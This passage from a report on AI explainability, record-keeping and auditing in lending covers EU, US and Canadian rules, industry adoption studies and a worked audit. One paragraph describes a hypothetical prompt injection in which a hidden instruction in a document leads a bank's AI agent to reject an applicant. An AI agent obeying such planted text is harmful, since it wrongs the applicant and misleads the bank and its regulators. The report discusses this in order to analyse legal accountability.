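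The start date for Article 86, the right to an explanation, is less clear. The delay covers the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the duties on logging, information and oversight. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those delayed. An applicant who relied on Article 86 today could face a long argument about whether the bank's model counts as high-risk yet, so EU data protection law is a safer choice for her.

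### What EU data protection law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them by purely automated means. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that suggested very good credit and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was insufficient. The city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling declined to do so, saying that Dun & Bradstreet had met its obligation, although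 the company had sent her nothing more.

She challenged this before a court in Vienna, which appointed an expert. The expert wanted the company to disclose the data it had used about her, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

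The EU's Court of Justice ruled that people have a right to an explanation. Even if the system is complex, the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used. A complex formula or a description of every step would not satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The judges added that a national court could accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

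The words "actually applied" come close to requiring that an explanation be faithful to the model, although the judges didn't say how to test this. A LIME surrogate that fits the model badly near the applicant's data would describe principles that the bank never applied to her. Shapley values wouldn't show how different data would have changed the result, so the bank would have to rerun the model to show that.

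Another part of the judgment may be more useful for the mistyped 4. The CJEU pointed out that people have a separate right to see the personal data a company holds about them and to check that it is correct. The applicant could use this right to find the 4 even if the bank never mentioned her job in its explanation.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that the details were a trade secret. The judges ruled that a company can't decide this for itself. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and may still decide that the customer can't see the formula. The judges also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a business secret.

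The GDPR right to an explanation applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. The court had already loosened this limit in an earlier case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score itself counts as the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A credit agency can therefore owe an explanation even though the lender sent the refusal. But the right may not apply if a loan officer really weighs the score against other evidence.

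Article 86 would then become important, since it covers decisions in which a person took part. But it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that its practical effect may be limited because the GDPR already provides a similar right. That seems right for fully automated refusals, but less so when a bank officer signs off each refusal.

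### American and Canadian rules

In the United States, Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It requires a lender that refuses an applicant either to give the specific principal reasons or to tell the applicant that they can request them. The official commentary suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) traces what happened to the CFPB's guidance on AI. In September 2023, the agency warned lenders in a second circular not to pick reasons from its sample checklist unless those reasons accurately reflected the decision. It withdrew this circular too in May 2025, but Regulation B itself contains the requirement, and the 2026 amendments left it unchanged.

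This duty turns some security problems into legal ones. Suppose someone hides an instruction in a document that the bank's AI agent reads, and the instruction causes the agent to reject an applicant. The bank, unaware of this, sends her a letter saying she was rejected because of her short time in her job. That reason is false, and giving it may break credit law even though the bank believed it.

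Guda and colleagues used agents to check the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product. The agents finished about four in five cases the same day, where the work had previously taken several days. Internal audits, rather than simulated attacks, uncovered the most serious failures. Because an outdated policy remained in their document store, the agents demanded extra checks that some customers no longer needed. The system also logged its calls to software tools, but nobody could match those calls to their cases.

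None of the agent software used in the deployment could, on its own, record a decision well enough to support a refusal letter. The team had to record the messages between agents as well as the calls to the model. This is a single deployment described by people who worked on it, but its unmatched logs are a real example of the scattered evidence that Solozobov warned about.

US bank supervisors also expect banks to manage the risks of their models. In April 2026 they replaced their main guidance, which dated from 2011, with a version that excludes generative AI and agents because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". The new guidance would normally cover the bank's scoring model but not a language model that writes loan memos, for which the bank would have to rely on its general risk management.

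In Canada, Guideline E-23 from the financial regulator OSFI takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers AI models at federally regulated banks and insurers. OSFI expects these institutions to keep an inventory of their models, including those they buy from other companies, rate the risk of each, and document and monitor it from design to retirement. The inventory could help a bank or insurer show OSFI which version of a model it was using on a given date. But the guideline covers only the institution's relationship with its regulator and gives applicants no right to an explanation.

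### What the bank must keep and tell the applicant

The refused loan would lead to different duties under each set of rules:

| Rules | What the bank must tell her | What the bank must keep |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, mostly from 2 December 2027 | On request, the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Logs under its control, for at least six months |
| GDPR, for fully automated decisions | On request, her data and how the system used them to reach the result | No fixed list or period |
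| Regulation B | The specific principal reasons, or notice that she can request them | Her application, other information it used and the reasons, for 25 months |
| OSFI's Guideline E-23, from 1 May 2027 | Nothing | An inventory and documentation of its models |

None of these laws clearly requires the bank to keep the paper form with "14" on it. Regulation B lets the bank keep only the typed figure, and the AI Act's logging duty covers events in the system, which received a 4. The bank should still keep the form and a full audit trail of the decision so that it can answer questions from the applicant, a court or a regulator. Keeping both for 25 months would satisfy the longest fixed period in the table.

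The bank could also tell her more than the law requires. Adding "4 months" after "length of employment" in an American refusal letter would take almost no effort, and she would see the mistake as soon as she read it.

### When the supplier holds the records

If a bank buys its credit-scoring model from a software firm, the AI Act requires the bank to explain why it refused an applicant, even though the firm holds much of the evidence. The firm must prepare detailed technical documentation for the authorities and the bodies that assess whether the system complies with the Act, but the bank gets the instructions for use instead.

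The rules on keeping logs don't close this gap, because each company has to keep only the logs under its control. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may hold the only log. It could delete that log after six months, and if the bank had to explain a decision two months later, it could no longer examine how the decision was made. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written by someone who helps deployers prepare for the Act, describes a common misconception among deployers that evidence is "the vendor's job".

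When a system uses a language model, a third company is usually involved, the model's developer. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted with staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, examines a hiring system built on another company's general-purpose model. The provider of the hiring system is responsible for making the whole system comply, but it depends on the model's developer for technical information. A developer may keep a closed model's details secret, and even an open model's inner workings are hard to understand. The missing information makes it harder for the employer to oversee the system, which affects the candidates. The study used a simplified system, so it shows where information can go missing but not how often it does.

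The July 2026 amendments strengthen the rules for the model's developer and the provider. The two must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs, and authorities can fine them if they don't. The requirement covers open general-purpose models, but not other free, open-source tools. The bank isn't a party to the agreement if it is only the deployer.

A bank that turns a general-purpose AI system into a credit scorer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give the bank access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider has clearly stated that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, which it could do by adding a sentence to its terms.

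Public bodies have more power than the bank to obtain documentation. Under the amended Article 77, an equality body investigating age discrimination can ask the authority that supervises AI systems for the relevant documentation, and that authority can demand it from the provider or the deployer. The bank has to rely mainly on its contract. Before buying the model, it could require the firm to provide a copy of every log, keep old versions of the model available for reruns, and preserve its records for as long as an applicant might dispute a decision.

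### Why a lawful log may not settle a legal question

Even with every log the law requires, the bank may be unable to answer a regulator's question. Suppose an officer opened the applicant's file at 10:14:07, and the system issued the refusal three seconds later. The regulator wants to know whether a person could have stepped in, which Article 14 is meant to ensure. The log records both times, but not whether the officer had the authority to overrule the score or whether the system would have waited.

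Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a log can settle a legal question only if it contains two things. The first is typing, which links each event to a legal category, such as "review by an authorised person". The second is the relation between events that the answer depends on, for example that an officer's authority was valid at 10:14 and that a refusal could not go out until the officer's review was finished.

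In Janssen's main example, one agent is allowed to read confidential documents about a business deal, and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. The company breaks the rules only if information from the documents reaches the traders. A log that shows the read followed by the message raises suspicion, but it can't show whether the message contained anything from the documents unless it also records what the message was based on. Tamper-evident storage wouldn't help, because nobody has altered the log.

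Janssen argues that a company can satisfy Article 12's duty to record events and still be unable to show that effective oversight was possible. Janssen doesn't claim that the article requires these richer logs. The argument is true almost by definition, like the proposition by Nian and colleagues about missing fields. Its practical importance depends on how often real logs lack the information needed to show that oversight was possible, and Janssen accepts that the point would be trivial if they already included it. The evidence so far suggests that many logs lack it. Guda and colleagues couldn't match tool calls to cases, and in the study that Shah and Kathrotia describe, few of the existing agent logs included approvals.

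Janssen has planned an experiment in which three panels of experts would answer the same questions about the same cases. One panel would see a plain log of actions, another would also see what information each action drew on, and the third would see all of this plus the legal categories. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions about how events were related, the theory would be wrong or trivial. Janssen has not yet reported results.

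The theory covers only yes-or-no questions about particular events. It doesn't apply to fairness, so a regulator couldn't use better labels to determine whether the bank's model disadvantages younger applicants. Better labels also wouldn't correct a false entry such as the clerk's 4.

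## How widely companies use these tools and what holds them back

Most of the EU's duties to explain and log AI decisions don't begin until December 2027, and American lenders have to give a refused applicant little more than a short list of reasons. Beyond such rules, companies decide for themselves how much to explain and record, and they have a reputation for doing very little of either. That reputation was roughly fair for explanation methods in 2020 but is now out of date, at least among engineers. The people affected by the decisions still seem to see few of the explanations these methods produce. Some of the most telling evidence about record-keeping comes from engineers who looked for a record and found that nobody had kept it.

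### How far use has spread

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies from 2019 to August 2025 in which researchers questioned or observed people who build AI at companies. "Responsible AI" covers fairness, privacy and safety as well as explanations. Before 2022, practitioners knew little about the free toolkits for explaining models or testing them for bias, and many had never heard of the ones researchers showed them. Since 2023, many have said they already use such toolkits at work. Some have adapted SHAP and LIME to highlight the features that matter to their own audiences. Some companies now assign the task of explaining a model and set goals for it, where engineers previously improvised.

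The growth is probably real, but its size is hard to judge. About two-thirds of the studies date from 2023 or later, so there are more reports of everything from those years. Researchers may also have interviewed more specialists in responsible AI as companies hired more of them. One study avoided this problem by questioning the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. They saw a shift towards treating AI ethics as important, but this change in attitude doesn't show how many tools were in use.

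The evidence is also mostly Western. Only nine of the 161 studies included anyone from Asia. Deng and colleagues give the share with American participants as about 80% in one part of their paper and 38% in another. Most of the studies examined predictive models, like the bank's scoring model, so they are a weaker guide to companies that use language models.

Financial regulators have firmer numbers. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. Three-quarters were using AI, and 81% of those, or about 61% of all the firms, used at least one explanation method. The most popular methods were feature importance (72%) and SHAP (64%), and over half of firms used three or more. AI use has spread since then, according to Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading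 despite 86% adoption* (2026), which covers the regulators' next survey, published in October 2026.

A bank that ran SHAP on just one of its AI uses would count toward the 81%, and the large UK banks in the 2024 survey had a median of 39 uses. The regulators describe feature importance as a general ranking of a model's inputs, so it can't explain why the model refused a particular applicant. The 81% also doesn't show whether anyone outside the firm saw an explanation.

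A firm outside the 81% may not need a separate explanation method, because it uses a scorecard that people can read directly or uses AI only for jobs where nobody needs a reason. Firms rated 62% of their uses of AI as low in "materiality", meaning their impact on the business and its customers, and only 16% as high. For example, a tool that sorts internal emails doesn't need a Shapley value for every email. The share of high-impact decisions that come with a tested explanation would be a more useful figure than the 81%.

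### Who sees the explanations

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at about thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists whose teams didn't yet use explanation methods, and the rest described how their organisations used them. The main users were engineers, who wanted to check a model before releasing it. Of eight examples the paper describes in detail, five were explanations for engineers, three were for other professionals, such as loan officers and content moderators, and none was for the person the model had assessed.

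Three years later, *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023) reported on interviews with 42 practitioners. Only one mentioned using explanation techniques in a live product to increase people's trust in it. This doesn't mean that only one company in 42 used explanations, because the interviews were about quality problems in general, a third of the interviewees worked at one company in Montreal, and others may well have used explanations for debugging. But it fits the earlier finding that companies mostly use explanations internally.

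Deng and colleagues found that practitioners in healthcare and finance now more often have the explicit job of designing explanations, and work with experts in those fields to make those explanations useful. More explanations are therefore probably reaching doctors and loan officers, but it's less clear whether more are reaching patients and borrowers.

Documentation has changed in a similar way. Until about 2022, many teams kept no proper notes on how they had designed, trained and tested their models. More recent studies describe standard procedures, internal databases of failures that users have reported, and employees whose performance targets include good documentation. This would help a regulator find out what the bank had built version 3.2 to do. But it isn't the same as an audit trail, because a bank could document its model perfectly and still have no record of what it fed into that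 model on 3 March.

### Who benefits and who pays

Engineers have adopted explanation methods fastest, and the methods help them most directly. For the Mozilla report *AI Transparency in Practice*, Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky (2023) surveyed 52 people who worked on making AI more transparent and interviewed seven others. Participants' main reasons for this work were to debug models and make them more accurate. Complying with the law and passing audits came last. One interviewee said that management put business first and would insist on transparency only if it became mandatory.

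More than 120 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies often give responsible AI less priority than other AI development. Responsible AI teams are short of staff and have to fit their checks into the product team's schedule and budget. This is even harder for startups, because they are trying to survive. The count shows that the complaint is widespread among the people researchers interviewed, but it doesn't measure how badly any one company is affected.

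This can be a rational choice for a company. A bank gains when an explanation helps its engineers find a bug, but if an explanation helps an applicant discover that a clerk typed 4 instead of 14, most of the gain is hers and the bank has to handle a complaint. A faster or more faithful method wouldn't change that. Pressure from customers can, and Deng and colleagues cite companies that took explanations more seriously once their customers asked for them. But those who need a car loan usually can't insist on an explanation, as a business can when it buys software.

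A company has more reason to want explanations from its AI tools when it loses money without them. For *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement* (2025), Shah, Hussein and colleagues interviewed ten engineers, in industries such as aerospace, cars and medical devices, who had used AI tools that turn written requirements into design diagrams. Nine complained that the tools didn't explain what they had done. One tool left out interactions between a car's braking system and its central controller without flagging the gap. Engineers had to check the diagrams by hand, sometimes for weeks, which used up much of the time the tools were supposed to save.

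Three of the ten engineers had stopped using the tools. This shows that a supplier could lose customers by leaving explanations out, though a small convenience sample can't show how often engineers give up on the tools. The engineers mostly wanted something simpler than a Shapley value, such as a link from each part of a diagram to the requirement behind it.

Regulation can create an incentive where customers don't. In *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (2024), Habiba, Habib and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. Four said they needed explanations for legal or regulatory reasons. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often use the prospect of regulation to win money and staff, even before a law takes effect. The EU's postponement gives companies 16 more months to prepare, but it could also weaken practitioners' case for preparing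 now.

The law can also produce explanations that nobody uses. One scientist interviewed by Bhatt and colleagues said that senior managers had strongly promoted explanations, which became a box to tick in some organisations. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", where a company sets up the right committees and paperwork but doesn't change what it does. A legal duty could raise the 81% to nearly 100% fairly quickly. Getting firms to test the explanations would take more, such as a regulator who asks for the test results.

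### Distrust of the methods

Many of the people who know explanation methods best don't trust them. Of the 19 builders who answered Mozilla's question about this, 12 distrusted the explanations outright and the other seven were sceptical or unsure. The sample is very small, but all 19 worked on transparency, so their distrust probably doesn't come from unfamiliarity.

Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people, most of them in industry, who had experience of explaining software that processes text. All 15 used SHAP, LIME or both, and 11 said that the methods they used weren't sufficient for their goals. They kept using them anyway, so dissatisfaction clearly doesn't rule out adoption. (The researchers had looked for people with this experience, so the 15 out of 15 isn't an adoption rate either.)

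Distrust may mainly affect what people use explanations for. An engineer who follows a wrong lead from SHAP loses some time, but a bank that copies it into a refusal letter gives the applicant a false reason and may break the law. It makes sense to accept a method for the engineer's work and reject it for the bank's letters. One practitioner interviewed by Côté and colleagues did roughly this, choosing a model that people could read for an application that had to meet regulatory constraints. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky also recommend readable models where people need to trace how a system reached its result, and they thought it too early to recommend any particular explanation tool.

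Some of the distrust may come from misreading explanations. Another of those practitioners recalled a Shapley value that was positive for a variable, though she expected it to be negative. The method might have been wrong, but the model might also have learned something strange from its data, in which case she needed to see the surprising value. Or the variable might have been correlated with another, so that the two shared the credit in an unexpected way.

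Trusting an explanation too much can be worse than doubting it. Deng and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which data scientists used charts they didn't fully understand to explain away suspicious behaviour by a model. Researchers reported similar cases between 2023 and 2025.

Better tools could solve part of the problem, mainly by testing the explanations they produce. The people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed complained that the field has no agreed way to measure the quality of an explanation and seldom has a correct answer to compare it with. For a scoring model, a toolkit could at least rerun each case with the stated reason changed and show the result next to the chart.

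Other doubts will remain however much the software improves. The impossibility theorem applies to Shapley values even when a program computes them exactly. An engineer who refuses to tell applicants that a negative Shapley value for income means they should earn more understands the technology and isn't being slow to adopt it.

### Choosing a method and learning to use it

Habiba and colleagues asked their 14 interviewees what made it hard to explain their systems:

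| Difficulty | Interviewees who raised it |
|---|---|
| Communicating with non-technical people | 10 |
| No standard approach | 7 |
| Understanding a black-box model | 6 |
| Balancing explanations against accuracy and other qualities | 5 |
| Winning people's trust | 5 |
| Limited resources | 3 |

Resources come last here, although shortages of time and staff are among the most common complaints in the wider review. The difference is probably due to the questions asked. Engineers talk about models and audiences when asked why a model is hard to explain, but about their employers when asked why responsible AI work is hard.

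Seven of the 14 wanted a standard approach. One said he couldn't find a ready-made tool and often had to build his own. Mozilla's interviewees, by contrast, said there were so many tools that they didn't know which to pick. Both complaints may have the same cause. Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations had no framework for deciding why they wanted an explanation, and without one it is hard to judge whether any tool is suitable.

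Choosing an explanation method is much easier once someone has written down the question it needs to answer. An engineer debugging a model needs a different method from an applicant who wants to know what would have got her the loan, so a single standard method would be a mistake. A regulator or trade body could help by writing a one-page guide that matches methods to questions.

More than 100 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed report that tools and guidelines are too abstract for the work people actually do. One surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, who struggled to apply the principles that big technology companies had published. Only 19 of the 161 proposed something new for a particular application, industry or stage of development.

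More than 120 studies report a lack of expertise, making it as common a complaint as lack of priority. It leads to some serious errors. In one study, practitioners tried to make a model fair by deleting the column for sex, which doesn't work if other columns carry the same information. In another, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what each one meant, then used whichever they liked to argue that the model was fair. Bhatt and colleagues' interviewees also had trouble with correlated inputs. One wanted to know how to assign importance when one feature affected another, which researchers still argue about.

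Training would help with many of these errors, and so would software that warns about them. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners often learn on the job, from mentors and coworkers, and that companies could do more to support this. But training doesn't give staff more time to check explanations. British financial firms rank a shortage of talent as the second-biggest non-regulatory constraint on using AI, so the people who could check the bank's explanations are likely to be the people it wants to build its next model.

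Some of the people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed also had trouble with explanation software because nobody was maintaining the libraries. A company that depends on a free library to write its refusal letters should probably pay someone to maintain it.

### Explanations that only engineers can read

Ten of the 14 people Habiba and colleagues interviewed found it hard to explain their systems to people without technical training. One called the gap in knowledge "the biggest gripe in the industry". The interviewees could use SHAP and LIME for technical and legal colleagues, but they had no standard method for end users. Several practitioners in the study by Côté and colleagues said much the same about managers and customers.

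Engineers may not find out that an explanation has failed. Some of Mozilla's participants said that experts in other fields often don't admit when they can't follow one. If a loan officer nods at a SHAP chart without understanding it, for example, the engineers have no reason to improve it.

Familiarity with explainable AI is uneven, even among well-educated staff. Weitz, Dang and André (2022), in *Do We Need Explainable AI in Companies?*, surveyed 50 employees of companies in Germany, 80% of whom had a degree. All of them had heard of artificial intelligence, but only 62.5% had heard of explainable AI. They still rated its relevance to companies at about 6 out of 7 on average.

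Companies can't rely mainly on training people to understand explanations, because a bank can't send its applicants on a course. It can instead give them an explanation that requires no statistics, such as "You told us you had been in your job for 4 months." Designers can help put explanations into plain terms. Deng and colleagues describe designers who tell engineers what users found confusing about a language model, so that the engineers can make its output easier to interpret.

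Clearer wording has limits, though. Most of the clinicians in the Michigan trial followed the biased model even when they could see its flaws. If a company tests an explanation on its own staff and their decisions don't improve, it has a good reason to drop the explanation and spend the money on something else, such as a second reader for difficult cases. It would still have to meet any duty to give the affected person a reason.

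### Large models and bought models

The usual methods become very expensive to run on large language models. Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees complained about computing costs, memory and delays, and said that methods such as SHAP and LIME become infeasible on the largest models. As a rough calculation, suppose a sampling method needs about 100 runs per input, as in the comparison of Shapley estimators. The bank's forty inputs would require 4,000 runs of a fairly small model, while an application file of 3,000 tokens would require 300,000 runs of a very large one. At one second each, those 300,000 runs would take about three and a half days one after another, and running them in parallel would be faster but no cheaper.

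Treating each of thirty paragraphs as one input would cut this to 3,000 runs, or 50 minutes, but give a coarser answer. Researchers may well find methods that need less computation, which could remove some of this obstacle. Even now, a bank rarely needs the full calculation for one applicant, since it can test a single suspected factor with a few dozen runs.

Cost is a much weaker reason not to explain ordinary prediction models. In the 2024 survey of British financial firms, the most common type of model was gradient boosting, which adds up many decision trees, at 32% of all uses. TreeSHAP can explain these models without sampling. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, made up 10% of uses.

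Five of the 14 practitioners in the German study worried that a model people can understand might be less accurate. Dhaini and colleagues heard the same concern, especially about medicine and law, where people need both accuracy and understanding. Rudin disputes this for data like that on a loan form, and the bank can settle the question by comparing the two kinds of model on its old loans. Keeping the black box is reasonable if it is clearly better at predicting who repays. If it's no better, the bank could avoid the difficulty of explaining it by using the model people can understand.

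A company that buys its model may not be free to make that choice. In the same British survey, outside suppliers provided a third of all uses of AI, up from 17% in 2022. The share was about two-thirds in human resources and in risk and compliance, where people are especially likely to ask for reasons. Among firms that used AI or planned to, 46% said they only partly understood the technology, largely because of models from outside suppliers, and 34% said they understood it completely.

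UK financial firms now also rely on suppliers for 53% of their most important systems, according to the regulators' latest survey (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one-third, which covered uses of every level of importance.

Better explanation software does little to help a firm in this position. Even if the contract lets the bank run SHAP on a bought model, the bank won't learn what data the supplier trained the model on, or whether the supplier changed it last week. Deng and colleagues also describe the reverse problem, in which a supplier that wants to check its model for bias may need data about real customers that only the bank holds. Contracts can solve both problems, and regulation can strengthen the weaker party, as the EU has tried to do with its rules on written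 agreements between suppliers.

### Why records go missing

The practitioners in these studies complain about records that nobody made or that someone overwrote. They don't argue that keeping a copy of the input is unsound, whereas engineers do doubt whether Shapley values are right.

One person Côté and colleagues interviewed worked on a recommendation system that represented items as lists of numbers and replaced those lists with new ones every day. By the time he heard about a bug, the numbers that had caused it were often gone, so he couldn't reproduce it. Another took over a model whose makers had kept poor notes on how they trained it, and had to rebuild it from scratch. A third worked with more than 50 data sources and struggled to keep track of which were reliable and which were experimental.

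Companies lost money in these cases, so weak incentives can't explain all of them. More likely, nobody had the job of keeping the record. Deng and colleagues found that documentation still suffers from unclear ownership, standards that vary between teams, and models that change faster than people can document them. Software that saves versions and inputs automatically could fix much of this, but someone still has to decide what to save, and agent software often doesn't make that easy. Guda and colleagues, for example, had to build their own records before they could support a refusal letter.

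A tamper-evident log needs little processing time or storage, so computing demands are a poor reason not to keep one. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. If the bank handled 1,000 applications a day, with 50 events in each, logging at those rates would take 2.4 seconds of processing a day, and 25 months of logs would take up about 19 gigabytes. Adding five megabytes of scanned documents per application would bring the total to about 3.8 terabytes, roughly the capacity of one hard disk.

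Those sums leave out the main expense, which is staff. Engineers have to match entries from different systems, lawyers have to decide how long to keep them, and someone has to control who can read them and answer requests from applicants. The bank also has to back up the data and protect it from theft. A small firm may find this a burden. But cost is a separate objection from speed, and a company that says logging is too slow should be able to show its measurements.

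Some firms are also right to keep fewer records. A music recommendation service has little reason to store its customers' listening records for two years, and privacy law discourages it. Fixing a bug may require only a few days of data. Longer storage makes sense for decisions about things like loans, jobs and medical treatment, where someone might have grounds for a complaint months later.

### Secrets, privacy and awkward evidence

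Some companies hold back because they worry about what an explanation would reveal. A participant in Mozilla's survey who worked on fraud detection pointed out that explaining why the system blocked a payment also tells fraudsters how to avoid being caught. Another feared that explanations would help people write malicious software that escapes detection. These are reasonable objections to giving the public detailed explanations, but a fraud team can still keep an audit trail by recording every decision in full and showing the record only to an auditor.

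Mozilla's participants also worried about their intellectual property. This worry is less convincing for a refusal letter, because a competitor couldn't rebuild the bank's model from "4 months in current job". Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky also point out that transparency doesn't have to mean publishing the algorithm or the data. An auditor may need much more information, but the bank can provide it in confidence, much as EU law already requires in disputes over trade secrets.

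Privacy concerns are harder to dismiss. Bhatt and colleagues report that some organisations worried that attackers could use a model's explanations to work out information about people in its training data. Even without an attack, an explanation that shows a loan applicant the most similar past borrowers could reveal those borrowers' details. A bank can avoid this by choosing another kind of explanation, but a full audit trail has to contain personal data. British financial firms named data protection and privacy as the biggest regulatory constraint on their use of AI, but many of them must also keep records for their regulators. Encryption and access controls only partly resolve this conflict.

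Companies might also hold back because they fear creating evidence against themselves. If the bank keeps the scanned form, it keeps proof that its own clerk made the mistake, and if it stores weekly checks of its explanations, it may be storing a list of letters that gave the wrong reason. Mozilla's participants didn't list this fear among their misgivings, but people wouldn't readily admit it to a researcher, so its absence proves little.

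Keeping no record is a risky strategy. A bank that can't show how it reached a decision may be unable to defend it, even if it was right, and Tesla's failure to produce its crash data may have hurt the company more than the data did. But many rejected applicants never complain, so a company could decide that the missing record will probably never matter. Software and training won't change that calculation, but a legal duty to keep the record would if the penalty for losing it were larger than the cost of what it might prove.

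## How auditors use explanations and records

A penalty for losing records matters only if someone asks to see them. That person is often an auditor, who checks many decisions rather than disputing one.

Suppose the regulator learns about the mistyped 4 and wants to know how the bank treated everyone else who applied that month. It appoints an audit firm to examine all 30,000 decisions from March.

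### One audit from start to finish

The auditors write down their criteria before they see any results, so that nobody can adjust the criteria to suit the findings. They choose four:

- The figures that reached the model match the application form.
- Each refusal letter names a factor that really lowered the applicant's chances.
- A loan officer reviewed every score within five points of the limit.
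- No age group's approval rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate, unless the bank can justify the gap.

Auditors can check the borderline scores only if the log has a field for human review. They also need access to the scanned forms, the refusal letters, version 3.2 of the model and the staff who run it. With the log alone, they could count approvals but couldn't rerun a decision or spot a typing error.

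The auditors draw a random sample of 300 decisions themselves, because the bank might pick tidy ones. If 1% of March's decisions contain a typing error, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The sample can't include decisions missing from the log, so the auditors also compare the number of log entries with a separate record, such as the mail room's count of letters.

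The auditors then run the stored inputs for the 300 cases through version 3.2. Suppose every score matches the log. The inputs could still be wrong, so the auditors compare them with the scanned forms and find six wrong entries for time in a job, five of them from one branch. They would have missed these errors without the forms. They also need version 3.2 to work out which errors changed a decision.

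A sample of 300 gives only a rough estimate of bias, so the auditors test for it using all 30,000 decisions. If the bank approved 64% of applicants aged 30 or over and 48% of younger ones, the impact ratio (the lower rate divided by the higher) is 75%, below the 80% threshold the auditors set. They can calculate this only because the bank recorded dates of birth.

The ratio doesn't show what caused the gap, but an explanation method can help auditors decide where to look. The auditors run SHAP on the younger applicants whom the bank refused and find that time in the job has the largest average attribution against them. Without this lead, they would have 40 inputs to test individually and 780 pairs that might matter in combination.

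Attributions can be misleading, so the auditors treat this one as a hypothesis. They give each younger applicant a longer time in the job that is still plausible for the applicant's age, then rerun the model and recalculate the ratio. If the ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.90, time in the job accounts for more than half of the gap. If it hardly changes, the SHAP attribution was misleading. They test the refusal letters the same way, by changing the factor that each letter named.

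*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) applies counterfactual tests to individual hiring decisions and sends those that score above a chosen threshold to a person for review. Setting the threshold too low gives reviewers more cases than they can handle, while setting it too high misses harm. A threshold that suited one dataset worked poorly on another, so an auditor examining a bank can't simply reuse a different lender's threshold.

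The auditors' report should include the results that complicate its main finding. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) describes cases in which a published rate supported one conclusion and another figure the audit had already computed supported the opposite one. The bank might like to announce that all 300 reruns matched, but readers also need to know about the six wrong inputs.

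Six months later, the auditors check whether the bank has fixed the problems. If they kept the March cases, they can run version 3.3 on them and see what changed because of the model. Comparing only the approval rates for March and September wouldn't show this, because any improvement might come from a different mix of applicants.

### Who does the audit and what they can see

The bank's own audit staff could do all of this, and would probably get the data fastest. But *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) points out that companies rarely share internal audit results, and that outsiders don't regard such audits as credible. The bank could instead commission an outside firm, which may get similar access but depends on the bank for its fee. Independent auditors, such as regulators, academics and journalists, don't need the bank's approval to publish, but without legal powers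 they may see only the system's outputs.

| Access | What auditors can establish | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether changing one fact changes the decision, and whether groups get different results | Whether they tested the version that customers get, and who approved it |
| Model internals | How the model computes a score, including behaviour that a limited set of test cases wouldn't trigger | Whether staff typed the right data or overruled the score |
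| Documents and staff | Who set the 20% limit, what the policy was and how officers use the score | Whether the model does what the documents describe |

Auditors can learn a lot from outputs alone. Using only pairs of applications, researchers found that a sentence about religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions. But an audit can miss disparities if it looks at too few outputs. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined a public employment agency in Barcelona, where women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers followed candidates through the whole process, they found five disparities between men and women. For example, the impact ratio for shortlisting was 0.758 for full-time jobs and 0.786 for mid-salary jobs. They could find these disparities only because they had data on the stages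 before hiring.

### What auditors say they lack

In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues catalogued 390 tools for AI audits and interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations. Of the tools, 184 helped auditors set or manage standards and 116 analysed a model's performance. Only 12 gave auditors controlled access to a company's models or data, 13 helped people push for changes after an audit, and 2 helped auditors communicate their results.

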